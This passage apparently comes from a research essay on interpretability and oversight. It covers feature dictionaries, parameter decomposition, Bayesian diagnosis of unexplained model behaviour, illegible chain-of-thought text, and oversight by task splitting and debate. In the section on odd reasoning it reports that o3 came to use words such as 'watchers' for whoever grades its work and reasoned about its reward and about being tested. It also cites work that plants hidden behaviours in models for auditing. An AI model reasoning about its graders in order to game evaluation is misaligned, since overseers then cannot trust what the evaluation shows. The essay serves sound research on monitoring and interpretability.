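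More recent dictionaries still leave a good deal out. The separate dictionaries in the SharedSAE study, for example, miss about 17% of the variation in activations. But this percentage is a poor guide to how well the model works without the missing part. A stricter test is to replace some of the activations with the autoencoder's version and estimate how much training an ordinary model would need to perform as well as the altered one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one layer of GPT-4 was replaced with an autoencoder of 16 million features, the result performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of the original effort.

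Bushnaq's team, whose core members mostly work at the interpretability company Goodfire, divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, expresses each table of weights as a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in the incoming activations and adds to the output along one direction. Training favours parts that are rarely needed, so that only a few matter for any given word.

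The method is also strict about which parts it counts as unnecessary. The model must keep working when any combination of them is removed. If one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect but removing only one does, so the method counts both as necessary. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones.

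Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with 67 million weights. They obtained about 10,000 active parts, of which 205 on average mattered at each position in a text. When they allowed the method up to eight times as many parts, it used nearly the same number, which suggests that this number depends more on the model than on the settings. The parts preserve more or less of the model's performance depending on what happens to those that supposedly don't matter.

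| Parts that supposedly don't matter | Loss | Training effort recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All left on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| All switched off | 2.94 | 12% |

A loss of 2.84 is only 5% worse than the original, but that gap represents nearly three-quarters of the training effort, so someone could honestly call the residual small or very large.

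The damage is greater when the search picks the worst combination. After 20 search steps, the difference between the two models' predictions was 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. After 160 steps it was 25, and the explanation had clearly failed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't yet know how much resistance a faithful explanation should have. According to a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, these searches also seemed important for finding the parts that really matter, which casts some doubt on circuits found by other methods.

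The most encouraging result explains how a model attends to recent words. One attention head in the model's second layer mostly attends to the previous word, but other heads in that layer do this to some extent too, so the behaviour looks scattered when researchers study heads one at a time. The new method gives a compact explanation because it doesn't treat each head as a unit. It found two parts, spread over several heads, that together direct attention to recent words. Removing one of them greatly reduced this attention, while removing other parts of the same kind had very little effect.

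The model as a whole looks much more like a case of complexity. Even if every part had a clear description, nobody could keep 10,000 descriptions in mind. Listing which 205 parts matter at one position takes about 1,400 bits if every selection is equally likely (arithmetic). Explaining a single behaviour may need only a handful of parts.

New tools are arriving quickly. In the summer of 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, announced HeadVis, which covers more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. To tell the three cases apart, we need to know how often such tools explain something that earlier ones could not, and a count of heads or features doesn't measure that.

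### Plausible explanations of random networks

A tool that always finds something meaningful cannot show that a behaviour has an explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders have this problem by training them on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models.

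A random network still receives real text, and different words still produce different activations. A feature that responds to the word "river" therefore has a clear description even in a network that can't do anything with the word. That description is accurate, but it describes the text and explains nothing the model has learned.

A random network is therefore a necessary control, but it must be compared with the trained network on a measure that can distinguish them. The Othello probes passed because their error rate was 15 times higher in the random network. The earlier control with a random GPT-2 showed that another useful measure is whether features reappear in new dictionaries. Experiments that change the model's behaviour are better still, because an untrained network has no skill that they could disrupt.

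### Why the successes may mislead

The record so far suggests behaviour that once looked inexplicable usually has a familiar explanation. But if researchers study 100 behaviours and write about only the ten they explain, readers will see ten successes and no failures. Figures such as the 45% of neurons in one layer of OthelloGPT or the 34% of one-layer networks with clean circles are more informative because the results behind them include the failures.

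The studies of modular addition and Othello also had little chance of finding an unfamiliar concept. People invented both tasks, and the rules of each fit in a few sentences, so a network that masters one may well use concepts that people already have. In the X-ray case, where nobody wrote the rules, the explanation is still incomplete.

Size is another problem. The network that adds numbers has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. Success in small networks shows that some puzzling behaviours have short explanations, but it is weak evidence of how many puzzling behaviours in a large language model have them.

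### A forecast made in advance

The claim that a better tool will one day explain a behaviour can be tested only if researchers write down beforehand what they expect a particular tool to achieve. The following example is a proposal, and its thresholds are illustrative.

| What to fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | An open language model's answers when it multiplies two-digit numbers, including its mistakes |
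| Tool and effort | A named version of parameter decomposition, two researchers, six months |
| Vocabulary | School mathematics and a published list of standard terms |
| Length | At most ten pages |
| Residual | The explanation predicts at least 90% of answers to new problems, and the model still gives at least 80% of its usual answers when the parts that supposedly don't matter are switched off in random combinations |
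| Control | Judges who don't know which network is which reject the explanations that the same procedure produces for a random network |

The limits on vocabulary and length connect the forecast to the three cases. Without them, a list of 50,000 rules or an explanation built on a newly invented concept would count as a success, and the result would not show whether a short explanation in familiar terms had been missing.

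An explanation should also predict the model's mistakes. Someone who assumes only that a good model multiplies correctly can predict most of its answers without knowing how it gets them. Predicting which problems the model gets wrong, and what it answers instead, is much harder to do by luck.

How much researchers learn from a failed forecast depends on how good their tool is. Suppose they start out thinking a behaviour is equally likely to be too complex, to use an unfamiliar concept, or to have a short, familiar explanation that no one has found. If they would find such an explanation 70% of the time when one exists, and never report a false one, then failing to find one lowers the chance that it exists from 33% to 13%. If they would find it 20% of the time instead, the chance falls only to 29%.

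Researchers could estimate that success rate by training networks on tasks with known short explanations and counting how many of those explanations a team finds without being told them. They should also include networks trained on random labels to see how often the team falsely claims success. Artificial tasks are probably easier than natural ones, so researchers should treat the measured rate as an upper estimate.

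Researchers should also record how the residual shrinks over time. A sudden drop, like the one that came after reordering the numbers for multiplication, suggests that an explanation had been missing, while a slow decline with each added rule suggests complexity. A long plateau is harder to interpret, because the residual may look the same until just before someone finds the right explanation.

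## How should several test results be combined into a verdict?

A better tool may take years to arrive, and the people who oversee a model often need a judgement sooner. They can combine existing results by asking how likely each one would be if the behaviour were too complex, if it used an unfamiliar concept, or if it had not yet been explained. How much they learn from a test depends heavily on whether it succeeded or failed.

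### Why success counts for more than failure

Suppose a team manages to teach a concept 60% of the time when people can learn it, and wrongly reports success 5% of the time when they can't. A success is 12 times as likely if people can learn the concept as if they can't (0.60/0.05), but a failure is only about 2.4 times as likely if they can't as if they can (0.95/0.40). If the team's success rate were 20%, a success would still be four times as likely if people can learn the concept, but a failure would be only 1.2 times as likely if they can't, which is almost no evidence. These rates are invented, but real teachers fail often enough that their successes are probably also stronger evidence than their failures.

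Even a good learner can fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. One grandmaster in the AlphaZero study found the program's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may need more examples, and they had given the players only a fixed amount of time. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

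A search for an explanation can fail even when one exists. *Reveree* (2026) analysed 852 failed attempts by AI agents to work out how a program functions and extract a hidden answer. Half of the attempts ran out of budget, and in another quarter the agent gave up. Programs differ from neural networks, but these puzzles are designed to have a solution, so the failures mostly reflect the agents' limits.

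Finding a short explanation is strong evidence against complexity if the explanation is faithful. Researchers often test a circuit's faithfulness by replacing the signals from the rest of the model, for example with those from another prompt, and measuring how much the output changes. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found in language models. In 13 to 24% of pairs, the usual faithfulness score favoured the circuit that matched the model's answers less often on new prompts.

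The choice of replacement can matter a lot. When Geng and colleagues compared edited versions of one known circuit, the worse version scored better in 4% of pairs if they replaced signals with those from other prompts, and in 53% if they used zeros. Their measure of which version is worse also relies on replaced signals, so it is imperfect too. A short explanation is more convincing if it holds up under several kinds of replacement.

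A complexity verdict is the least secure of the three. Unless researchers can prove a lower limit on the length of any explanation, as they nearly can for random labels, the evidence is mostly failed attempts to find a short one, and a single success would overturn the verdict. An alien-concept verdict normally rests on a successful explanation, although somebody may later describe the concept in familiar terms. A missing-explanation verdict becomes certain only when somebody finds the explanation.

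### A worked example

Suppose researchers find a feature in a language model that affects its answers, but nobody can describe it. They start with a 40% probability that it is a complexity case, 20% an alien-concept case and 40% a missing-explanation case. They then find the feature in independently trained models. Later, people learn to recognise it from examples but can't state a rule. The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

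| | Complexity | Alien concept | Missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Likelihood of finding the feature in other models | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability after that result | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Likelihood that people learn it but can't state a rule | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability after both results | 8% | 53% | 39% |

A likelihood is the chance of seeing a result if a given case applies. Based on the predictions made at the start, the likelihoods for other models are high for an alien concept, low for complexity and in between for a missing explanation.

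To update the probabilities, the researchers multiply each one by its likelihood. This gives 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 for complexity, 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 for an alien concept and 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 for a missing explanation. These products add up to 0.48, so the researchers divide each by 0.48 to make the probabilities add up to 100%.

We update on the teaching result in the same way, starting from the new probabilities. The likelihood is 0.1 for complexity, because learners would rarely master the whole behaviour, and 0.3 for a missing explanation, because people can't always put ordinary ideas into words. The products are 0.025 for complexity, 0.167 for an unfamiliar concept and 0.125 for a missing explanation. Dividing each by their total gives 8%, 53% and 39%.

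Both results favour an alien concept, but the probability of a missing explanation has hardly moved from 40%. Nearly all the probability that the alien concept gained came from complexity. To distinguish an alien concept from a missing explanation, the researchers need a result that would be much more likely in one case than in the other, such as the outcome of a serious search for an explanation in familiar terms. If a team that finds such explanations 70% of the time when they exist finds none, the probability of a missing explanation falls to 16% and that of an alien concept rises to 73%.

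### When one fault affects several tests

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that if we already knew which case applied, knowing one test's result would not help us predict another's. Medical researchers use the same formula to combine diagnostic tests, and *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* warns that the formula gives wrong answers when the tests depend on each other. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that the second test is worse at detecting a disease in people whose first test was negative when the two tests tend to agree. For example, two swabs may both miss an infection because the patient has very little virus.

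In interpretability, the shared cause could be a feature dictionary. Suppose researchers use one dictionary to look for the feature in two other models, and there is a 20% chance that a fault would make it show a match in any model. The chance of a single match is still 0.3, 0.8 or 0.5 in the three cases. The researchers find a match in both models.

| Probability after two matches | Complexity | Alien concept | Missing explanation |
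|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 14% | 48% | 38% |
| Allowing for the shared fault | 25% | 38% | 37% |

If the behaviour is too complex and false leads occur independently, the chance of getting two is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But a faulty dictionary would produce both at once, so the true chance is about 0.21. The probability of complexity should therefore stay at 25%, where it was after one match, whereas assuming independence cuts it nearly in half.

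Faulty dictionaries are a realistic worry. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were frequent ones. All four types still explained about 71% of the variation.

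A dictionary like this would probably miss a rare concept that people lack. Researchers who relied on it might then choose poor teaching examples, fail to shorten their explanations and find no match in other models. All three failures would seem to point to complexity, even though the dictionary caused them. Standard scores might not reveal the problem. Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on real models while keeping some parts of the dictionaries fixed at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and worked about as well for making targeted changes to a model.

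Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, find exceptions to the idea that agreement among several independent instruments is better evidence than repeated results from one. For example, if an unreliable instrument would give random answers, getting the same answer ten times from one instrument is a sign that it works. But *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2022) argues that using different instruments regains its value if unreliable ones are consistently biased.

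Feature dictionaries seem closer to the biased kind, since they consistently favour frequent features. Retraining a dictionary from new random weights can show that a result was an accident of one training run, but every new version may miss the same rare concept. Running at least one test without a dictionary is safer, for example by choosing teaching examples directly from the model's behaviour.

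### What to test first

The easiest step is to check the tool on a control where the answer is known. Partly random dictionaries and networks with random weights can both serve as controls. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each partly random dictionary. Schut and colleagues checked their method on familiar chess concepts before looking for new ones. On new positions, the directions it found passed 99% of checks for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. A method that captures some familiar concepts imperfectly may also miss unfamiliar ones.

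If the tool passes, the next step is to look for the feature in other models, which takes computing time but no human learners. Researchers may not even need to describe the feature. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates whether two models solve a task in the same way before anyone has worked out how either one does it.

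After that, researchers can try new vocabulary, either by training a new word for the feature or by defining a candidate concept and checking whether it shortens the explanations of behaviours they held back for testing. This takes more skilled work, but if it produces an ordinary description, the search can stop. A human study should usually come last, because it needs suitable learners, a comparison group and good teaching material, and the earlier steps help to supply the material.

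Testing in this order can bias the results. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that estimates of a test's accuracy are generally biased if only people with certain earlier results take it and the analysis ignores this. Likewise, if people are taught only features that appeared in other models, their success rate won't apply to features that didn't. Researchers could correct for this by also including a small random sample of the rejected features in the human study.

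### Behaviours with several parts

The 8%, 53% and 39% in the worked example are the probabilities that each case applies. They don't mean that 53% of the behaviour rests on an alien concept. If a behaviour is a mixture of cases, each part needs a separate calculation.

A model that sorts insurance claims might settle 70% of them with a familiar rule about missing documents and another 20% with a feature that nobody can name. The last 10% might seem to depend on hundreds of exceptions. The rule needs no further diagnosis, and researchers can run the tests above on the unnamed feature. The exceptions may be a case of complexity, but researchers should first check whether a few concepts would cover most of them.

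An average over all claims would hide the exceptions. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in these situations. This is a good reason to report the exceptions separately, though it doesn't show that every exception is inexplicable.

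The parts must also be separable. Researchers could switch off the mechanism for missing documents and see whether the model still treats the unusual claims as before. If it doesn't, the parts interact, and a separate verdict on each may be misleading. Teaching can have the same problem. Schut and colleagues looked for a single concept behind each of AlphaZero's plans but acknowledge that a plan may contain several. A player who learned only one of two necessary concepts might still choose the wrong move.

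### When to report no verdict

The evidence supports no verdict if the tool failed its control or if every result depends on the same doubtful dictionary. Repeated failed searches also aren't enough for a verdict of complexity if nobody has measured the team's success rate.

A verdict is also premature if it depends on debatable starting probabilities. Someone persuaded by the argument about exceptions might start the worked example at 60% complexity, 10% alien concept and 30% missing explanation. The same two results would then give 17%, 39% and 44%, making a missing explanation slightly more likely than an alien concept. The researchers could still report that complexity has become much less likely, since this is true in both calculations, and leave the choice between the other two open. How much certainty they need before acting depends on how serious a mistake would be.

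### Testing the verdict on models with known mechanisms

No published study appears to have tested this kind of three-way verdict on models where the right answer was known, though several have tested the tools whose results would go into it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make a model with a known answer: compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, or force a network to follow a chosen mechanism during training.

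Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used both ideas to build 86 small transformers with known circuits. They made most of these by training a more realistic network to follow a compiled program. During training, they swapped intermediate values between two inputs in both the program and the network, and rewarded the network when its output changed in the same way as the program's. They also penalised it if changing any part outside the intended circuit affected the output. Most of the networks took 1 to 8 hours to train. Results on the networks were clear enough to show that one popular circuit-finding method beat another.

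Other benchmarks plant rules or behaviours in language models. *Pando* (2026) gives models ten pieces of information and trains them to make yes-or-no decisions using decision trees that depend on one to four of those pieces. It then tests whether interpretability methods recover the planted rule. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviours and found that success at uncovering them varied greatly with the training method. Behaviours taught through artificial documents were easier to find than those taught through demonstrations. A success rate measured on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore be wrong for another, which would make likelihoods based on it wrong too.

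*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides large artificial datasets for testing feature dictionaries. The features in the data are known, and some are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that one type of dictionary could reproduce activations better without learning the true features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists evaluation among the field's open problems.

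These benchmarks can show how often a tool misses a mechanism, but not how often researchers would confuse the three cases. The programs in InterpBench are short and use familiar operations, so to somebody who hadn't seen the code, they would all be behaviours that have not yet been explained. A proper trial would also need networks trained on thousands of arbitrary exceptions, and networks that use an invented concept, unfamiliar to the team making the diagnosis, across many tasks. Some networks should combine all three cases.

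The team would diagnose each network without knowing how it was made, and we could use its record to replace the invented likelihoods with real ones. The trial would have to be fairly large, because if the team recognised 18 of 30 alien-concept networks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 77% (arithmetic).

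## What do the tests say about reasoning text that people cannot read?

Reasoning models provide a real puzzle for the tests. These language models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. A model can get that reward without writing a readable chain of thought, and some of this text is very odd.

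### What the odd text looks like

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, quotes an early version of the company's model o3, which wrote phrases such as "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". This version comes from a training run that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had examined with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). Words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" sometimes appear for no obvious reason when o3's reasoning breaks down.

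Other models mix languages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card of February 2026 reports that Apollo found 0.55% of a later model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times GPT-5's rate of 0.016%. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, but they were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

Reasoning text that people cannot read has four possible explanations. It may be shorthand for reasoning that would take pages to write out, which would make it a complexity case. It may use a word in a new sense that no human word has, which would make it an alien-concept case. It may have an ordinary cause that nobody has identified, or it may have no effect on what the model does after writing it. Researchers should rule out this last possibility first, because otherwise they may search for a meaning the text doesn't have.

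The accounts predict different results, although these predictions are hypotheses too.

| Account | Delete the odd text | Replace it with ordinary words | Give readers a glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand for long reasoning | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds only if the replacement is much longer | Readers need a very long one |
| Words with a new meaning | Accuracy falls | Familiar synonyms fail, but a full definition may work | A few entries help in many texts |
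| An ordinary cause | Depends on the cause | A translation works if the words are merely foreign | A dictionary may be enough |
| Text that does no work | Accuracy holds or rises | Accuracy holds or rises | No glossary helps |

### Gibberish from a faulty server

One example of unreadable reasoning text turned out to have an ordinary cause. Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) that R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often wrote gibberish when reasoning about hard science questions. In one case it wrote that "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot".

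Jose had accessed R1, an open model that anyone can run, through a commercial provider. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist, repeated the experiment with Jose's code and a different provider. Both runs used 100 questions with three answers each, and another language model scored how hard each chain of thought was to read.

| | Original provider | Second provider |
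|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Texts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. Both providers apparently stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so the precision alone does not explain the difference. The original provider had probably set the model up badly in some other way. In his reply, Jose accepted that faulty setups had contaminated his results.

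On the questions where the original texts were least readable, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second provider's. This comparison exaggerates the difference between providers because nostalgebraist picked the questions on which the original provider had done badly. The overall results in the table do not have that problem.

The scores need careful interpretation. None of the second provider's texts scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were hard to read but not gibberish. The judge's complaints about them included chemical notation and repetitive explanations. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes limits to using language models to judge legibility, and difficulty in reproducing the illegible reasoning of OpenAI's models in open models.

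The re-run shows that the gibberish was no better than readable reasoning. Jose pointed out that it might still have been better than nothing, and nostalgebraist agreed that the experiment had not tested this. A removal test therefore needs three versions of each text: the original, one with the unreadable passages deleted, and one with readable passages in their place.

### How useless text can survive training

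The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) suggests how training can preserve text that has no use. The model's reasoning contained short bursts of random-looking tokens unrelated to the text before them, and the text after them mostly continued as if they weren't there.

A model writes by drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The report's detector flags rare tokens whose probability is at least e², or about 7.4, times lower than if every token were equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is a probability of at most about 1 in 740,000. Such tokens can still appear by accident, because there are many of them and a chain of thought is long. If their combined probability were 0.01% at each step, a text of 10,000 tokens would contain one on average. When the final answer is correct, training can reward the whole text, including the accidental tokens,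 so the model becomes more likely to write the same gibberish again.

Researchers have trained models to produce unreadable reasoning text on purpose. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes small models trained on school arithmetic with a high sampling temperature and a bonus for randomness, both of which encourage unlikely tokens. The gibberish increased while accuracy held steady or improved. One text had strings of code and foreign characters between its steps, but the steps were ordinary arithmetic: $800 − $240 = $560, and $560 ÷ $80 = 7 weeks.

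The gibberish almost disappeared when the researchers lowered the temperature from 1.5 to 1.3 or removed the bonus. But on a larger and harder set of problems, a model trained at the higher temperature wrote some gibberish even without the bonus. The cause in this experiment is therefore mostly known. The researchers judged the gibberish useless by reading it, and did not test whether deleting it changed the model's accuracy.

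Some odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several independent training runs, probably because the runs started from the same model and used similar training. Their recurrence doesn't show that they meant anything.

### Removing, rerunning and translating

Researchers can measure whether a passage matters without understanding it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did this for mathematical reasoning by small Qwen models. They restarted the model from each point in its chain of thought, usually 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

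importance of a step = chance of the original answer just after the step − chance just before it

In one reasoning text, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The chance of reaching its final answer did not change the first time, but rose from about 52% to 94% the second time, when the model found a sign error. The two sentences look equally important to a reader. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps, capable ones scored above a simple baseline but well below the best achievable score.

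Readable text can also have no effect on a model's answer. In 61% of the smallest Qwen model's responses with thinking mode on, the model was already more likely than not to answer correctly from the first step onwards, so deleting an ordinary sentence from one of these responses might not change the answer. Researchers should therefore compare the effect of deleting odd passages with that of deleting readable passages of similar length from similar places.

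Rerunning can also miss text that matters. Suppose a model always writes the same piece of shorthand at a certain point and then depends on it. Restarting just before the shorthand gives the same results as restarting just after it, because the model writes it again, so the shorthand's measured importance is zero. A deletion test avoids this, but only if the model can't put the shorthand back.

In another test, Jose generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions. More readable reasoning was not consistently more or less accurate overall, although readability made a difference in one direction or the other on many individual questions. Jose thinks some of his results still suggest that models make some use of illegible text, but he is unsure how much bad servers affected those results.

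When reasoning text mixes languages, the closest thing to a paraphrase test is to restrict the model to one language or script. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), making QwQ-32B-Preview reason only in Chinese about Chinese prompts cut its accuracy on mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. On Chinese exam questions, however, mixing seemed to hurt performance. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that restricting models to Latin or Chinese script sometimes more than doubled their performance, and that models mix languages more on harder tasks.

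Foreign words can thus be useful, useless or harmful. When they help, it is probably because they fit better, as when a bilingual person switches languages for a better word, and a translator could explain the text. But these restrictions change the whole chain of thought, so to test the effect of the foreign words, researchers would need to translate only those words.

No one appears to have published a test of how o3's answers change when only the odd words in its reasoning are deleted or paraphrased. People outside OpenAI would struggle to run one because they normally see only summaries of its models' reasoning.

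### Can another model use the text?

If a chain of thought contains real steps towards an answer, a second model should be able to continue from it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this with 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long openings of each text (the first 2%, then 4%, and so on) and measured how often the weaker models finished the problem.

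More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning text, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third. Calculating the correlation from the 12 models' overall rankings gives only about −0.17, which could easily be chance, so the trend is less certain than the reported figure suggests.

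Text can also be unhelpful without being odd, because a strong model may skip steps that are easy for it but that a weaker model needs. Roytburg and colleagues did not study odd words separately. They could do so by giving the weaker models each text with its odd words intact, deleted or translated. If deleting the words made no difference, they probably carried nothing that those models could use.

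If another model benefits from the text, that would not show that people could use it too. Machine-only synonyms such as "lack" work on models but baffle people, and subliminal learning works best between models with the same starting weights. It would help to test the text on a copy of the original model as well as on unrelated models. If only the copy benefits, the text may be a private code of that model, or cues that happen to suit its weights.

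### What a glossary could show

The best evidence that odd words can carry meaning comes from the o3 training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early on. As training continued, it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading its work. Spotting this took a lot of manual reading. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or testing.

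These words have changed their meaning, but the new meanings are familiar concepts. "Watchers", for example, can be completely defined as "whoever may be checking", an idea people have had for a long time. Until somebody worked out what the words meant, they were a case of behaviour that had not yet been explained.

Nobody has offered a similar definition of "illusions" or "overshadows" that holds up. Researchers could look for one by running a glossary experiment, which nobody appears to have done. They would write the glossary from half of the texts, then show readers passages from the other half and ask them to choose the model's actual next sentence from several options. One group of readers would have the glossary, another would have the same definitions attached to the wrong words, and a third would have no glossary.

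If a few ordinary definitions improved predictions, the words would be new labels, as "watchers" is. A word that readers could learn but not define would be a better candidate for an alien concept, as in other teaching tests. Shorthand for complex reasoning would need many glossary entries, each useful in only a few places. The glossary should come from the same version of the model as the test passages, because the words' meanings shifted during training.

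### Trying to train a shorthand

If odd text is compressed reasoning, pressure to write less should produce more of it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes attempts to create such a shorthand by rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for keeping to a token budget. The model became more concise but did not develop a shorthand. With a mix of 10-token and 500-token budgets, it used about 270 tokens on the problems with the 10-token budget and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% of those with the 500-token budget.

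Tighter length limits did not produce a code either. After training on a fixed budget of 50 tokens, the model mostly used up the budget and guessed. In a problem where one runner covers 200 metres in 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds, it repeatedly gave the winning distance as 14 metres instead of 56. In another run, the budget shrank gradually and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text was still generally legible. These results count against the idea that models readily invent a working shorthand, though a much larger model might manage it.

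We learn less from comparing released models, because developers change many things at once. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about chains of thought, dispute whether newer models write less oddly than o3. One points out that published extracts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still contain "marinade" and "illusions", perhaps because all three models were built on the same base. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but reasoning can be harder to monitor without being harder to read.

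A cleaner experiment would start from one saved version of a model and continue its training twice, with a single difference between the runs, such as a small penalty for words that don't fit their sentences. If the odd words vanished and accuracy held, the model didn't need them, although they might still have meant something. If accuracy fell, researchers would have to check whether the penalty had removed useful reasoning or merely made training less effective.

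## What does each verdict require of overseers?

An overseer is anyone who must approve, check or correct a system's behaviour, such as a rater who scores a model's answers during training or an engineer who reviews its code. Overseers can use the verdict to decide what help to ask for. If the behaviour is too complex, they need a way to check the whole without holding it in mind. If it uses an unfamiliar concept, they must learn the concept or find a translator they can trust. If it has not yet been explained, somebody has to look for the explanation.

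### Complexity: splitting the work

If a behaviour is too long for one person to check, several people can check parts of it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried this with lay people and the model GPT-5-mini. The model broke each question into about nine parts, answered them all and rated its confidence in each answer. People gave their own answers to the parts where its confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

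On the questions where the model was least confident, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points for fact-finding questions, 25 for questions about long texts and 18 for very hard academic questions. For the long texts, the model referred only 0.5% of the parts to people, so most of that gain probably came from its own answers. These figures are rough because the test covered only 122 questions from eight collections. Over the full test set of 952 questions, people and model together were right 69.2% of the time with this method, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. Combining their answers without splitting the work did as well, at 69.3%.

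Splitting the work did not help on three collections of conversations about deception. The model had divided the conversations by subject, so people might check gardening advice when the question was whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. The whole can fail even when every part passes inspection, so someone must be responsible for judging the whole.

Research with no clear right answer is even harder to divide into parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that the parts would still need judgement, and that existing methods can't combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. Suppose 20 reviewers each have a 95% chance of being right about their part. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. If they are all wrong only when the same assumption is false, the chance is 95%. Without knowing how the errors are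 related, an overseer can't say how much to trust the combined answer.

### Complexity: debate before a judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, the honest side can point to it, and the judge has to check only that step.

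The results with human judges are mildly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single AI argued for one statement, true or false, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

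The gain is less impressive than it looks. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, and judges who dropped their first opinion and guessed would have reached about 50%. The final score corresponds to 53 correct answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point lead over consultancy could also be chance (arithmetic).

Combining judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled them across small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

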